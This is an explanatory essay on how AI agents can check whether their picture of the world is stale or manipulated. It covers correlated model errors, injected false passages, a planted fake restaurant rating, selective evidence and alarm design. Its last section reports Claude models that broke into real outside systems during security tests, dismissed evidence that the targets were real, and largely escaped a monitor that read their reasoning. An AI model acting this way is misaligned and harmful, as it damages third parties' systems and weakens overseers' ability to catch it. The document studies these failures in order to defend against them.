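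Even a small shared cause of error can make two sources wrong at the same time more often than all their separate causes do. Suppose each source is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once about one time in 10,000. If a fifth of each source's errors come from a shared cause, that cause alone makes both wrong 0.2 per cent of the time. Adding the errors that coincide by chance brings the total to about one in 480, some 20 times the rate for independent errors.

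An operator can look for shared causes of error by listing what each source depends on, including the original observer, the database, the refresh job, the network and the company that runs it. They can test directly for a shared refresh job by stopping one in a test copy of the system and seeing which feeds freeze. They can also check whether the sources were wrong at the same times in the past, although rare shared failures may not appear in a short record.

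### How often language models make the same mistake

Asking a second model is a convenient way to check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

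Later studies found similar overlap in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not show which one.

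*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Earlier work on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Asking the same model again is worth even less. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the estimated underlying correlation was about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families, and the median was 1.00 between repeated answers from one model. A common formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

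$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of opinions and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.6 even an unlimited number of models is worth fewer than two independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 answers from one small model to rough-estimation questions were worth 1.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

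Checking against a very different model can help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Errors by leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose an agent asks one model 1,000 yes-or-no questions and asks a second model the same ones. Each is wrong on 100, and software raises an alarm whenever they disagree. If each model is wrong with probability $p$, both are wrong with probability

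$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The table applies this formula to independent errors and to the two correlations from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

| | Independent | Correlation 0.07 | Correlation 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's errors caught | 90 | 84 | 52 |
| First model's errors missed | 10 | 16 | 48 |
| False alarms | 90 | 84 | 52 |
| Chance of error when both agree | 1.2% | 2.0% | 5.3% |

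If two models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, that chance is 5.3 per cent, although both answers may sound equally sure.

A second model that differs more from the first may also be less accurate. If it were wrong on 250 questions and its errors had a correlation of 0.07 with the first model's, it would catch 66 of the first model's errors, compared with 52 at a correlation of 0.42. But it would also raise 216 false alarms instead of 52. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much work it takes to investigate an alarm. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found that the panel with the most independent evidence did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

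A different kind of check may be better than another model. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took the majority answer from 16 attempts at each of 150 competition mathematics questions and tried three ways of replacing wrong answers. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer. Reasoning by a different model improved some weaker results but had no clear advantage over the more accurate model alone. Running a program to calculate the answer corrected more errors than it introduced at every threshold they tried.

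None of these studies tested whether models notice stale information. For a claim about the present, such as whether a shop is open, the agent would learn more by phoning the shop than by asking several models to read the same web page.

### Paying for a source that is rarely needed

An independent source costs money every day, while the fault it would catch may occur once in several years. If serious divergences happen $\nu$ times a year, each would cost $H$, and the source lets the agent avoid a share $d$ of that cost, it is worth having when

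$$\nu\,d\,H > K + F a,$$

where $K$ is the yearly cost of the source, $F$ the number of false alarms a year and $a$ the cost of handling each one.

Suppose the purchasing agent's database freezes once every two years, and each freeze leads to 6,000 euros of bad orders. A scale under the shelves that prevents 80 per cent of the loss saves 2,400 euros a year on average. If the scale costs 1,000 euros a year and causes ten false alarms a year at 30 euros each, the total cost is 1,300 euros a year, so it is worth buying. But if half the freezes also block the scale's readings, it saves only 1,200 euros a year, which is less than it costs.

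Such estimates are unreliable when failures are rare, because few operators have seen enough failures to know $\nu$ or $H$. Some industries therefore require a backup instead of leaving the choice to each operator. Bhatti and Humphreys note that deep-water drilling vessels that hold their position with thrusters must carry an acoustic system that works without GPS. The system measures distances to beacons on the sea floor, so it is useless to a ship crossing the ocean. Ships once had a more general backup in Loran-C, a network of radio stations on land, but the US Coast Guard shut it down in 2010, and one shipowner can't replace a network like that.

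The easiest independent source to add is often one the agent already has for another purpose, like the cars' cameras or the airliner's inertial sensors. The main work left is writing the software that compares the two sources. This comparison needs to be automatic, because people may stop looking at an instrument whose readings have matched the main one's for years.

If each comparison costs money, the agent can compare sources only for important decisions and a random sample of the rest. For instance, the purchasing agent could ask a supplier to confirm every order above 1,000 euros and one in 50 smaller ones. If a fault made every small order wrong, the agent would place 50 of them on average before one was checked, so the operator should choose the sampling rate based on how many bad orders the business can afford.

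## When someone else chooses what the agent sees

Someone who wants to mislead an agent can work around its checks, or tamper with a source that would otherwise be independent. What a detector can still do depends on how much of the agent's input that person controls:

- **False items among true ones.** The true items are still there, so a detector can look for contradictions. It can also look for claims that come from the wrong source.
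- **True items selected to mislead.** No item is false, so a detector has to show that something is missing.
- **A completely fabricated setting.** The story has to stay consistent over time and with anything the agent can observe by another route, so a detector can look for a point where it doesn't.

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts manipulation into six classes by target. Four target an agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions, and the other two target groups of agents and the human supervisor. Many of the paper's examples involve hidden instructions, but an agent's picture of the world can also go wrong without them. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, many of the classes have no standard benchmark, so the available measurements come from separate studies with different tasks.

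### False items among true ones

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, built POTEMKIN, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. In one set of experiments, agents searched for evidence on 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset and judged whether each was true. Every search returned ten passages, including one, three or five false ones written by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is the percentage of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one.

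| Model | No false passages | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 37.3 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4 | 33.3 | 58.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 66.2 |
| All | 7.9 | 40.2 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

The first false passage caused most of the harm, even though nine other passages remained. If all ten had addressed the same point, a majority vote would have rejected the false one. The other nine may often not have addressed the exact claim, which left the false passage as the only direct evidence. Searching for contradictions can't help in that case, because there are none to find.

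The wording of a passage is also a poor guide to whether it is true. False passages in a neutral news-agency style led to wrong verdicts 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for formal, citation-heavy passages and 36.9 per cent for vague rumour. A filter that looks for suspicious language would be weakest against the most effective passages. Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident. Judging by the percentages, though, each group had only about 15 claims per model, so that difference could be due to chance.

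All five models date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test on newer ones, with half the passages false. The rate of wrong verdicts was 26.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39.1 for GPT-5.2, 46.5 for Qwen3.5, 48.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 52.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The average was 42.5 per cent, down from 58.4 for the older models. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

Two simple defences made false passages less likely to succeed, but agents then completed fewer ordinary tasks. One defence discarded text that a language model rated as improbable, and the other told the agent to scrutinise whatever its tools returned. In an exploratory test, the first cut the success rate of false passages from 41 per cent to 22 per cent, and the second cut it to 14 per cent. But with no false passages present, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83 per cent to 48 per cent with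 the first defence and 54 per cent with the second, because the agents also rejected genuine results.

### Whether a source is entitled to make a claim

A more selective approach is to check where each piece of text came from and what it should contain. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. A delivery platform lists one restaurant at 4.5 and another at 3.9. The owner of the second writes in its "tags" field, meant for words like "spicy", that the platform has updated the restaurant's rating to 4.9. The agent believes this and orders there. A guardrail that reviews the agent's actions doesn't flag the order, because it makes sense given what the agent now believes.

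PIPES checks each tool result before the agent reads it:

1. Software divides the result into parts, such as the fields of a restaurant listing or the separate emails in an inbox.
2. Ordinary code checks fields with a fixed format, such as numbers, and then treats them as trusted.
3. A language model compares each free-text part with an expectation of what it should contain. A tag should describe food, for example, and shouldn't announce a rating.
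4. The same model checks provenance, meaning whether the part contradicts information from a more trusted source. The owner's 4.9 contradicts the platform's 3.9.
5. The software removes any part that fails either check.

Emails and web pages can be about almost anything, so PIPES bases the expected content on what the agent was doing. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the expected email is one from GitHub containing a login code.

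Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on 195 cases from six kinds of task, including food delivery, travel booking and work on code repositories. In each case, an attacking model controlled one part of one tool result and had ten attempts to make the agent do something the user hadn't asked for. After each failure, the attacking model could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The percentages in the table are averages over the six kinds of task.

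| Defence | Gemma 4 31B: attacks that worked | Gemma 4 31B: ordinary task score | GPT-5.6 Luna: attacks that worked | GPT-5.6 Luna: ordinary task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 90.6 | 21.6 | 84.0 |
| Review of proposed actions | 21.0 | 82.5 | 14.8 | 76.2 |
| PromptArmor (removes injected instructions) | 33.7 | 91.2 | 10.7 | 83.6 |
| DRIFT (removes instructions, reviews actions) | 11.4 | 83.1 | 7.1 | 79.5 |
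| PIPES | 2.3 | 92.5 | 1.1 | 86.5 |

PIPES let through the fewest attacks on average, and agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as without it. It was weakest on travel bookings with Gemma, where 2 of 28 attacks (7.1 per cent) worked. Comparing expectations seems to matter more than provenance. In structured fields, PIPES flagged nearly all the false text for not belonging there, and it rarely flagged anything on provenance alone.

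As Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge, PIPES doesn't test whether a claim is true. A false value can pass if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trusted. Tuesday's figure from the purchasing agent's frozen stock database would pass, because it is a number in the right field from the right database, and PIPES checks numbers only for their format. The tests left out attackers who control several parts at once or tamper with the record of where something came from.

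A filter that relies on expectations could remove news that should change the agent's picture of the world, because such news is often unexpected. For example, a cancellation might arrive while the agent is looking for a login code. If the filter removed it, the agent would have a stale plan, and a benchmark of ordinary tasks might never include such a case.

### True items chosen to mislead

Suppose a hotel has 100 genuine reviews, 60 good and 40 bad, and a site shows an agent only 20 of the good ones. Any check that examines each review separately and accepts all 100 will also accept any 20 of them, however unfairly they were chosen. These 20 are misleading only because of which reviews the site left out.

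If the agent knew the overall mix of reviews, it could detect the selection at once, because a random sample of 20 would contain no bad reviews only about one time in 128,000. Without that knowledge, 20 good reviews are what it would expect from an excellent hotel. Search tools built in good faith also rank results by relevance rather than sampling at random, so a one-sided set of results is weak evidence of bad faith.

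Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, measured how much an agent's decisions change when only the selection of what it reads changes. A language model wrote 100 short posts about remote work, ranging from strongly in favour of offices to strongly in favour of working from home, with equal numbers at each strength and in each tone. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B read 50 posts and then recommended a company policy. It chose "remote-first" in all 50 trials when the posts were balanced or favoured remote work. When 40 posts favoured the office and ten were neutral, it recommended a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 trials. Changing only the order of the posts made no significant difference. A small version of Gemma 4 chose the hybrid policy every time, whatever it read.

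Since models differ so much, an operator would like a cheap way to find the vulnerable ones. Usman's counterfactual evidence audit shows an agent five posts in favour of the office and, in a separate run, five matching posts in favour of remote work. After each set, the agent makes six decisions, for example on office investment and hiring. Each answer scores 0 for the office option, 1 for hybrid and 2 for remote. With $n$ pairs of runs and $k$ posts in each, the effect of selection on one decision is

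$$\Delta^{(k)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\big(Y_{\text{office},s} - Y_{\text{remote},s}\big),$$

where $Y$ is the score. Zero means that the selection made no difference on average, and $-2$ means that it decided everything. The audit measures $\Delta^{(5)}$ and takes it as a forecast of $\Delta^{(45)}$, the effect of 45 other posts chosen in the same way.

Usman fixed the procedure in advance and tried it on three model families that had not been used to design it, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision. The rank correlation between the audit's forecasts and the longer test's results was 0.855. The forecasts were off by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.44 for a forecast of no effect. For Granite 4's choice of work policy, the audit gave −0.95 and the longer test −1.00. With an effect of 0.2 in either direction as the threshold, the audit flagged nine combinations, all correctly,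 but missed four others that the longer test showed to be vulnerable, so a combination that passes the audit may still be unsafe.

Warning the agent barely helped. When Usman told seven models that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have over-represented one view, the average effect of selection shrank by only 0.025, which could be chance ($p = 0.281$), and for some models it grew. A warning doesn't supply whatever may have been left out, so the agent can only guess how far to correct.

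The newest agents in the study resisted one-sided documents better. Usman tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. After correction for the number of tests, 45 such documents had no significant effect on any of the 18 combinations. The largest effect was −0.40. With 20 pairs of runs per combination, the study could have missed moderate effects, so Usman doesn't treat the result as proof of robustness. All the results also come from one topic and from model-written posts.

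The audit shows how easily selecting what an agent sees changes its conclusions. An agent whose conclusions never changed would not be ideal, because it would be ignoring evidence. The audit can't show whether today's search results are one-sided. To detect that in a live feed, the agent needs information about what it did not receive.

### Finding out what is missing

The simplest method is to number the items. If a supplier numbers its notices and the agent receives 41 and 43, the agent knows that 42 exists and can ask for it. The supplier has to sign each notice together with its number, or an intermediary could remove one and renumber the rest to hide the gap.

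An agent can't tell from numbering alone that the latest item is missing. If it has received everything up to 41, it doesn't know whether 42 exists. The supplier can solve this by regularly signing the latest number with an expiry time, like the timestamps for software updates. The numbering also has to match what each customer requested. If a supplier uses one series for all its customers, each customer will constantly see gaps and learn to ignore them.

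Numbering items doesn't help if the person who numbers them also chooses which ones the agent sees. A hotel owner who rejects bad reviews before numbering the rest produces a series with no gaps. Reviewers then need a way to publish their reviews that the owner doesn't control.

An append-only public log provides one. Anyone may add an entry, and nobody can remove one without leaving evidence. Web browsers already use such logs for the certificates that identify websites. A common design works as follows:

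1. Software computes a hash of each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash is left. That final hash depends on every entry, so changing or deleting any of them changes it.
3. The log's operator signs the final hash along with the number of entries.
4. To prove that the log contains a particular entry, the operator supplies the hashes needed to recalculate the final one. For $n$ entries this takes about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or 20 for a million entries.
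5. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

If guests' own software sent their reviews to such a log, a booking site could still hide the bad ones, but an agent that read the log would find them. The agent has to be sure it has found every entry about the hotel. It can download the whole log or use an alphabetical index that comes with similar proofs. A proof that two entries are next to each other in the index shows that there are no entries between them.

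A log contains only what people put into it, so it has no record of an unhappy guest who never wrote a review. False entries also stay in it as permanently as true ones.

The operator of a log could also keep two versions and show one of them only to the agent. Observers can detect this by comparing the signed final hashes they received. If two hashes differ for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that the operator signed two different histories. The observers need a way to communicate that the operator doesn't control.

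An agent can make a rougher comparison without any log, by having the same search run from another account or another country. Suppose someone shows an altered view to a share $g$ of all observers, including the agent. Comparing notes with $k$ others chosen at random reveals a difference with probability

$$1 - g^k.$$

If half of all observers see the altered view, comparing the agent's view with those of five other observers reveals the alteration 97 per cent of the time. One comparison is enough if only the agent sees the altered view. Comparisons can't help if everyone sees it, as when a hotel owner hides bad reviews from the whole public, so they work best against someone who targets a particular agent. Search results also differ between users for harmless reasons, such as language and location, which will cause false alarms. Signed hashes avoid this problem because two unaltered copies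 of the same log always match.

### When a deception leaves nothing to detect

Someone who controls everything an agent receives can also supply the numbering, the log and the other observers. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out exactly when a deception becomes undetectable in physical systems such as power grids and water networks. The opponent in their model knows everything about the system and can falsify some sensor readings, interfere with the system itself, or both. The monitor knows the system's equations exactly.

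Let $y(x_0, u, t)$ be the readings at time $t$ if the system starts in state $x_0$ and the opponent does $u$, with $u = 0$ for no interference. The deception is undetectable exactly when there are two starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ for which

$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{at all times } t.$$

The left side is what the monitor receives during the deception, and the right side is what it would have received in a history with a different start and no deception.

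A monitor's verdict depends only on its readings, so it must give the same verdict when a deception and an honest history produce the same readings. If it raised an alarm during the deception, it would also raise one in the honest history, where nothing was wrong. If no honest history matches the readings, a monitor that knows the equations can work this out and raise the alarm. The proof applies beyond power grids to any agent that judges its surroundings by what it receives.

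For linear systems, in which the effects of separate causes simply add up, the condition becomes one that engineers can calculate. Subtracting one side from the other shows that an undetectable deception exists if the opponent can produce some movement of the system that leaves no trace in the readings. If the system follows $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$ and its readings are $y = Cx + Du$, this is possible when some number $s$, some non-zero $x$ and some $g$ satisfy

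$$(sI - A)\,x = Bg \qquad \text{and} \qquad Cx + Dg = 0.$$

The matrices $B$ and $D$ describe what the opponent can reach, so an engineer can work out in advance which combinations of sensors and valves would allow a perfect deception, and protect one sensor or valve in each.

A monitor that tracks readings over time is much harder to fool than one that checks each moment separately. False readings pass the separate checks as long as they match some possible state at each moment, even if the system could never move from one of those states to the next.

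A watermark in the controller's commands exposes replays, but it doesn't change which deceptions are undetectable in the worst case. Ferrari and Teixeira (2021), in *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*, propose watermarking the sensor's readings instead. The sensor transforms its readings in a way that keeps changing according to a secret it shares with the controller, and the controller reverses the transformation. If someone without the secret alters the readings on the way, the reversal gives wrong values, which show up in the residual. This protects the connection between sensor and controller, but it doesn't help if someone causes the sensor itself to take a false reading, because the sensor will transform that reading like any other.

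### An agent with one channel of its own

Suppose a deceiver controls the purchasing agent's stock database, inbox and web searches, but the agent gets readings directly from the scale under the shelves. The theorem's reasoning implies that the deceiver can invent any stock levels that match the shelves' actual weight. Say a box of paper weighs 12 kilograms and a carton of toner 3, and the shelves hold 30 boxes and 40 cartons. To make the agent believe there is more paper, the deceiver lists 35 boxes and 20 cartons in the database. The agent can't tell the false stock from the real one, because both would weigh 480 kilograms.

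The deceiver then has to keep the two versions in step as goods leave:

| Event | Actual paper and toner | Reported paper and toner | Weight on the scale (kg) | Weight implied by the report (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 and 40 | 35 and 20 | 480 | 480 |
| 20 cartons of toner leave | 30 and 20 | 35 and 0 | 420 | 420 |
| 30 boxes of paper leave | 0 and 20 | 5 and 0 | 60 | 60 |
| The agent sends out the last 5 boxes | 0 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 60 | 0 |

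The deception fails when the agent relies on boxes that don't exist. The deceiver can postpone this by reporting that the shipment is late, because real shipments are sometimes late too. An agent that limits how long it will accept this excuse ends the deception sooner.

The scale also limits how much stock a deceiver can invent. To invent one box of paper, the deceiver has to hide four cartons of toner, so with 40 cartons on the shelves, they can invent at most ten boxes. But the scale doesn't protect against a false price or a forged email, so the operator should choose a channel that measures what the agent's most expensive decisions depend on.

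The agent must also know which channel the deceiver doesn't control. If it took a vote among all its sources, the fabricated ones would outvote that channel. If the deceiver controls every channel, the agent can detect the deception only through mistakes in the fabricated story. A more intelligent agent would be better at finding mistakes, but it still couldn't tell a story without any from an honest history.

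Knowing how things stood before the deception began rules out some explanations of what the agent sees. According to *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015), a monitor with complete information about the starting state can miss an attack only if the opponent's actions have no net effect on the readings. It would always detect an attack that only falsified a sensor, because it could predict the correct reading. A stockroom is less predictable, since customers and deliveries arrive at irregular times, but a shelf count from a day when the operator trusted the records would still force the deceiver to start from the true figures.

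These results assume an exact model and an opponent who knows everything. In practice, an agent that reads text has only a loose idea of what it would see if no one were deceiving it, so it will accept many stories that a monitor with an exact model would reject. Real deceivers also don't know everything, and they make mistakes like the tracking errors in the airliner simulation.

### How agents handle a small fabricated world

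A second set of experiments by Zhan and colleagues gives some idea of how well agents notice a fabricated setting. The researchers added invented papers that cited one another in circles to a database of 9,878 real scientific papers, then asked agents for literature reviews. GPT-4o opened at least one invented paper in 94.6 per cent of runs and Qwen2.5 in 96.1 per cent. Among the newer models, the figure was 51.1 per cent for GPT-5.2, 58.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.0 for Qwen3.5. An agent can open an invented paper without believing it, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 also listed some among the key works in their field.

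Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened an invented reference in only 25.3 per cent of runs, partly because it looked up fewer papers. In runs where it retrieved a paper and followed its references, the figure was 50.9 per cent. But its answers also show a useful habit. When asked about Adam, a well-known training method, it remarked that the original paper was missing from the search results and relied on what it already knew instead of following the invented references.

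In effect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the database against its training, which the fabricator didn't control. A genuine database on that subject would almost certainly have contained the famous paper, so its absence suggested that something was wrong. A model can make this check only for facts that predate its training cutoff and haven't changed since. Its training can't provide this morning's stock level or a hotel's latest reviews to compare with what it is shown.

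## What the agent does when a check raises an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does next. It won't if the agent overlooks it among false alarms, or reads it and finds a reason to carry on.

### One real alarm in twelve

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 checks a day, and on average one of the items it checks has really diverged from the world. The check detects 90 per cent of divergences and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound items. An average day then brings 0.9 true alarms and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of items that have diverged, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate,

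$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 9.99} \approx 0.083,$$

so about one alarm in twelve is real. Perfect detection would barely help, because it would raise the share only to one in eleven. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to almost one in two.

When eleven out of twelve alarms are false, people soon start ignoring some of them. If they investigate only a quarter, a check that detects 90 per cent of divergences in effect detects 22.5 per cent. A check that detected only 60 per cent would prevent far more harm if people investigated every alarm.

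A second, independent check helps a great deal, as repeated trips along the same road do for a car. With the same error rates as the first, it raises the share of alarms that are real to 89 per cent and has to run only eleven times a day. However, the two checks together detect 81 per cent of divergences instead of 90.

### Alarms only for changes that affect the decision

Many true alarms also require no action, because the change in the world doesn't affect what the agent should do. Suppose a purchasing agent buys from the cheapest of three suppliers. If all three raise their prices by 5 per cent, a drift test fires, but the agent is still buying from the cheapest. It should switch, however, if a rival drops its price below the current supplier's, even though the agent's own costs haven't changed.

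Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose a monitor called RADAR that tests for the second kind of change and ignores the first. Let $f(z; X)$ be the cost of decision $z$ under conditions $X$, and $z_0$ the decision now in force. The monitor estimates the optimality gap,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[f(z_0; X)] - \min_z\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[f(z; X)],$$

which is how much more the current decision costs than the best one available today. It raises an alarm if the gap is above a tolerance $\tau$ by more than chance would explain. The procedure is as follows:

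1. The software infers how the decision maker weighed competing aims, such as cost against reliability. It looks for the weights under which the original decision comes closest to being optimal on the data from that time.
2. It takes a window of recent data and splits it at random into two halves. On the first half, it finds the best alternative under those weights.
3. On the second half, it calculates the average extra cost $\hat\Delta$ of the current decision compared with that alternative. Using fresh data matters because an alternative chosen and judged on the same data would look better than it is.
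4. With $m$ items in the second half and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of the cost differences, it raises an alarm if $\sqrt{m}\,(\hat\Delta - \tau)/\hat\sigma$ exceeds a threshold.

For continuous monitoring, the software repeats steps 2 to 4 at set review times, keeping the weights from step 1 fixed and applying a Bonferroni correction for the number of reviews. Given enough data in each window, the alarm comes within $w + s - 2$ observations of an abrupt harmful change, where $w$ is the window length and $s$ is the number of observations between reviews. With a window of 200 and a review every 50 observations, the alarm comes within 248 observations.

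In one experiment, a simulated shop divided its shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories, with each image from a fashion dataset standing for one unit of demand. The harmless shift replaced some kinds of clothing with others but kept the three groups' shares of demand the same. The harmful shift changed those shares so that a better division of shelf space existed, although the current division cost about the same as before. The table gives the percentage of 50 trials in which each test raised an alarm.

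| Shift | Size | RADAR | Test for any change in inputs | Test for a change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.3 | 4 | 90 | 4 |
| Harmless | 0.6 | 4 | 100 | 12 |
| Harmless | 0.9 | 6 | 100 | 6 |
| Harmful | 0.3 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Harmful | 0.6 | 38 | 28 | 10 |
| Harmful | 0.9 | 68 | 66 | 4 |

RADAR is better mostly because it raises fewer false alarms. On the largest harmful shift, it did only slightly better than the test on the inputs, and both missed about a third of cases.

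The researchers also applied the method to records from Atlanta, where the police grouped 78 patrol areas into six zones in December 2011 and kept that plan until March 2019. An ordinary change detector was above its threshold at every review, so it didn't indicate when the plan needed replacing. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016 and kept raising it. The replacement plan cut workload imbalance by 43 per cent and response times to urgent calls by 5.8 per cent, which confirms that a better plan existed by 2019. However, nobody knows when the old plan became inadequate, so we can't tell whether the June 2016 alarm was early or late.

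The method needs a formula for how bad a decision is, which a police department may have but an assistant answering email usually lacks. It also relies on the recent data being accurate. If the purchasing agent's price feed froze on Tuesday, the monitor would keep rating Tuesday's supplier as the cheapest. The feed therefore needs its own checks, even when RADAR raises no alarm.

A tool-using agent can use a simpler version of this idea. When a check flags a value, the software reruns the planning step with the new value and interrupts the work only if the agent would now act differently. The software should log the other alarms, since those changes may still affect later orders.

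### Evidence that models explained away

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes agents that had plenty of evidence that their picture of the world was wrong but acted on that picture anyway. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models' picture was wrong from the start rather than stale.

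| Model | Evidence available | How the model explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Many real web domains, bot protection on a real sign-up page, and outside security scanners that installed its malicious software package | An elaborate simulated internet, with the scanners as scripted actors |
| An internal research model | Genuine security certificates | A sealed copy of the whole internet, in which neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets |
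| Claude Opus 4.7 | A live website with real users' data, which the model recognised as real | Part of the exercise, because the site was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A reachable machine that it briefly suspected was unrelated to the test | Part of the exercise |

When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, it largely accepted the models' account that they had believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased. The main evidence comes from showing each tool result to a separate copy of the same model, without the history. Copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real in its written reasoning for only 1 per cent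 of its actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72 per cent and had not addressed the question for the rest. Copies of the research model judged 66 per cent of the results to be real, compared with 31 per cent of actions for which the model had called the evidence real during the incident.

Part of the gap may come from the method, since the copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model did not have to mention the subject. The research model also had some real grounds for doubt, because a well-known public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. But it also tended towards doubt, and it admitted at least some bias whenever the researchers questioned it about its reasoning afterwards.

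Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When the signs of a real network were made clearer just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the malicious package, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. The STALE benchmark found a similar gap between recognising a change and acting on it, but the gap is more dangerous here. The model stopped uploading by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

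Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, so further proof of this made no difference. Its mistake was to assume it had permission. It continued in about 69 per cent of replays with the original evidence, in 23 per cent when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator told it directly that access was forbidden. In nearly all of that 23 per cent, it only read data. An alarm is more likely to work if it identifies the assumption that the action depends on.

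Warnings also lost much of their effect within a few turns. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 55 per cent after one turn of the model's own work and 40 per cent after three. Software should therefore repeat the warning before each risky action or block the action until someone clears the alarm.

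The models also needed a way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when its target became unreachable, but the command didn't work because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times before the run ended. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working exit and a promise of no penalty, and in every replay the model gave up within four turns of losing its target.

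A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But reasoning can also help the monitor, which would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model hadn't written down that it was doing harm. An operator can run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm.

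Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in Anthropic's simulated version of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so these rates may be a poor guide to how they would behave on a real network.

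### True inputs that look false

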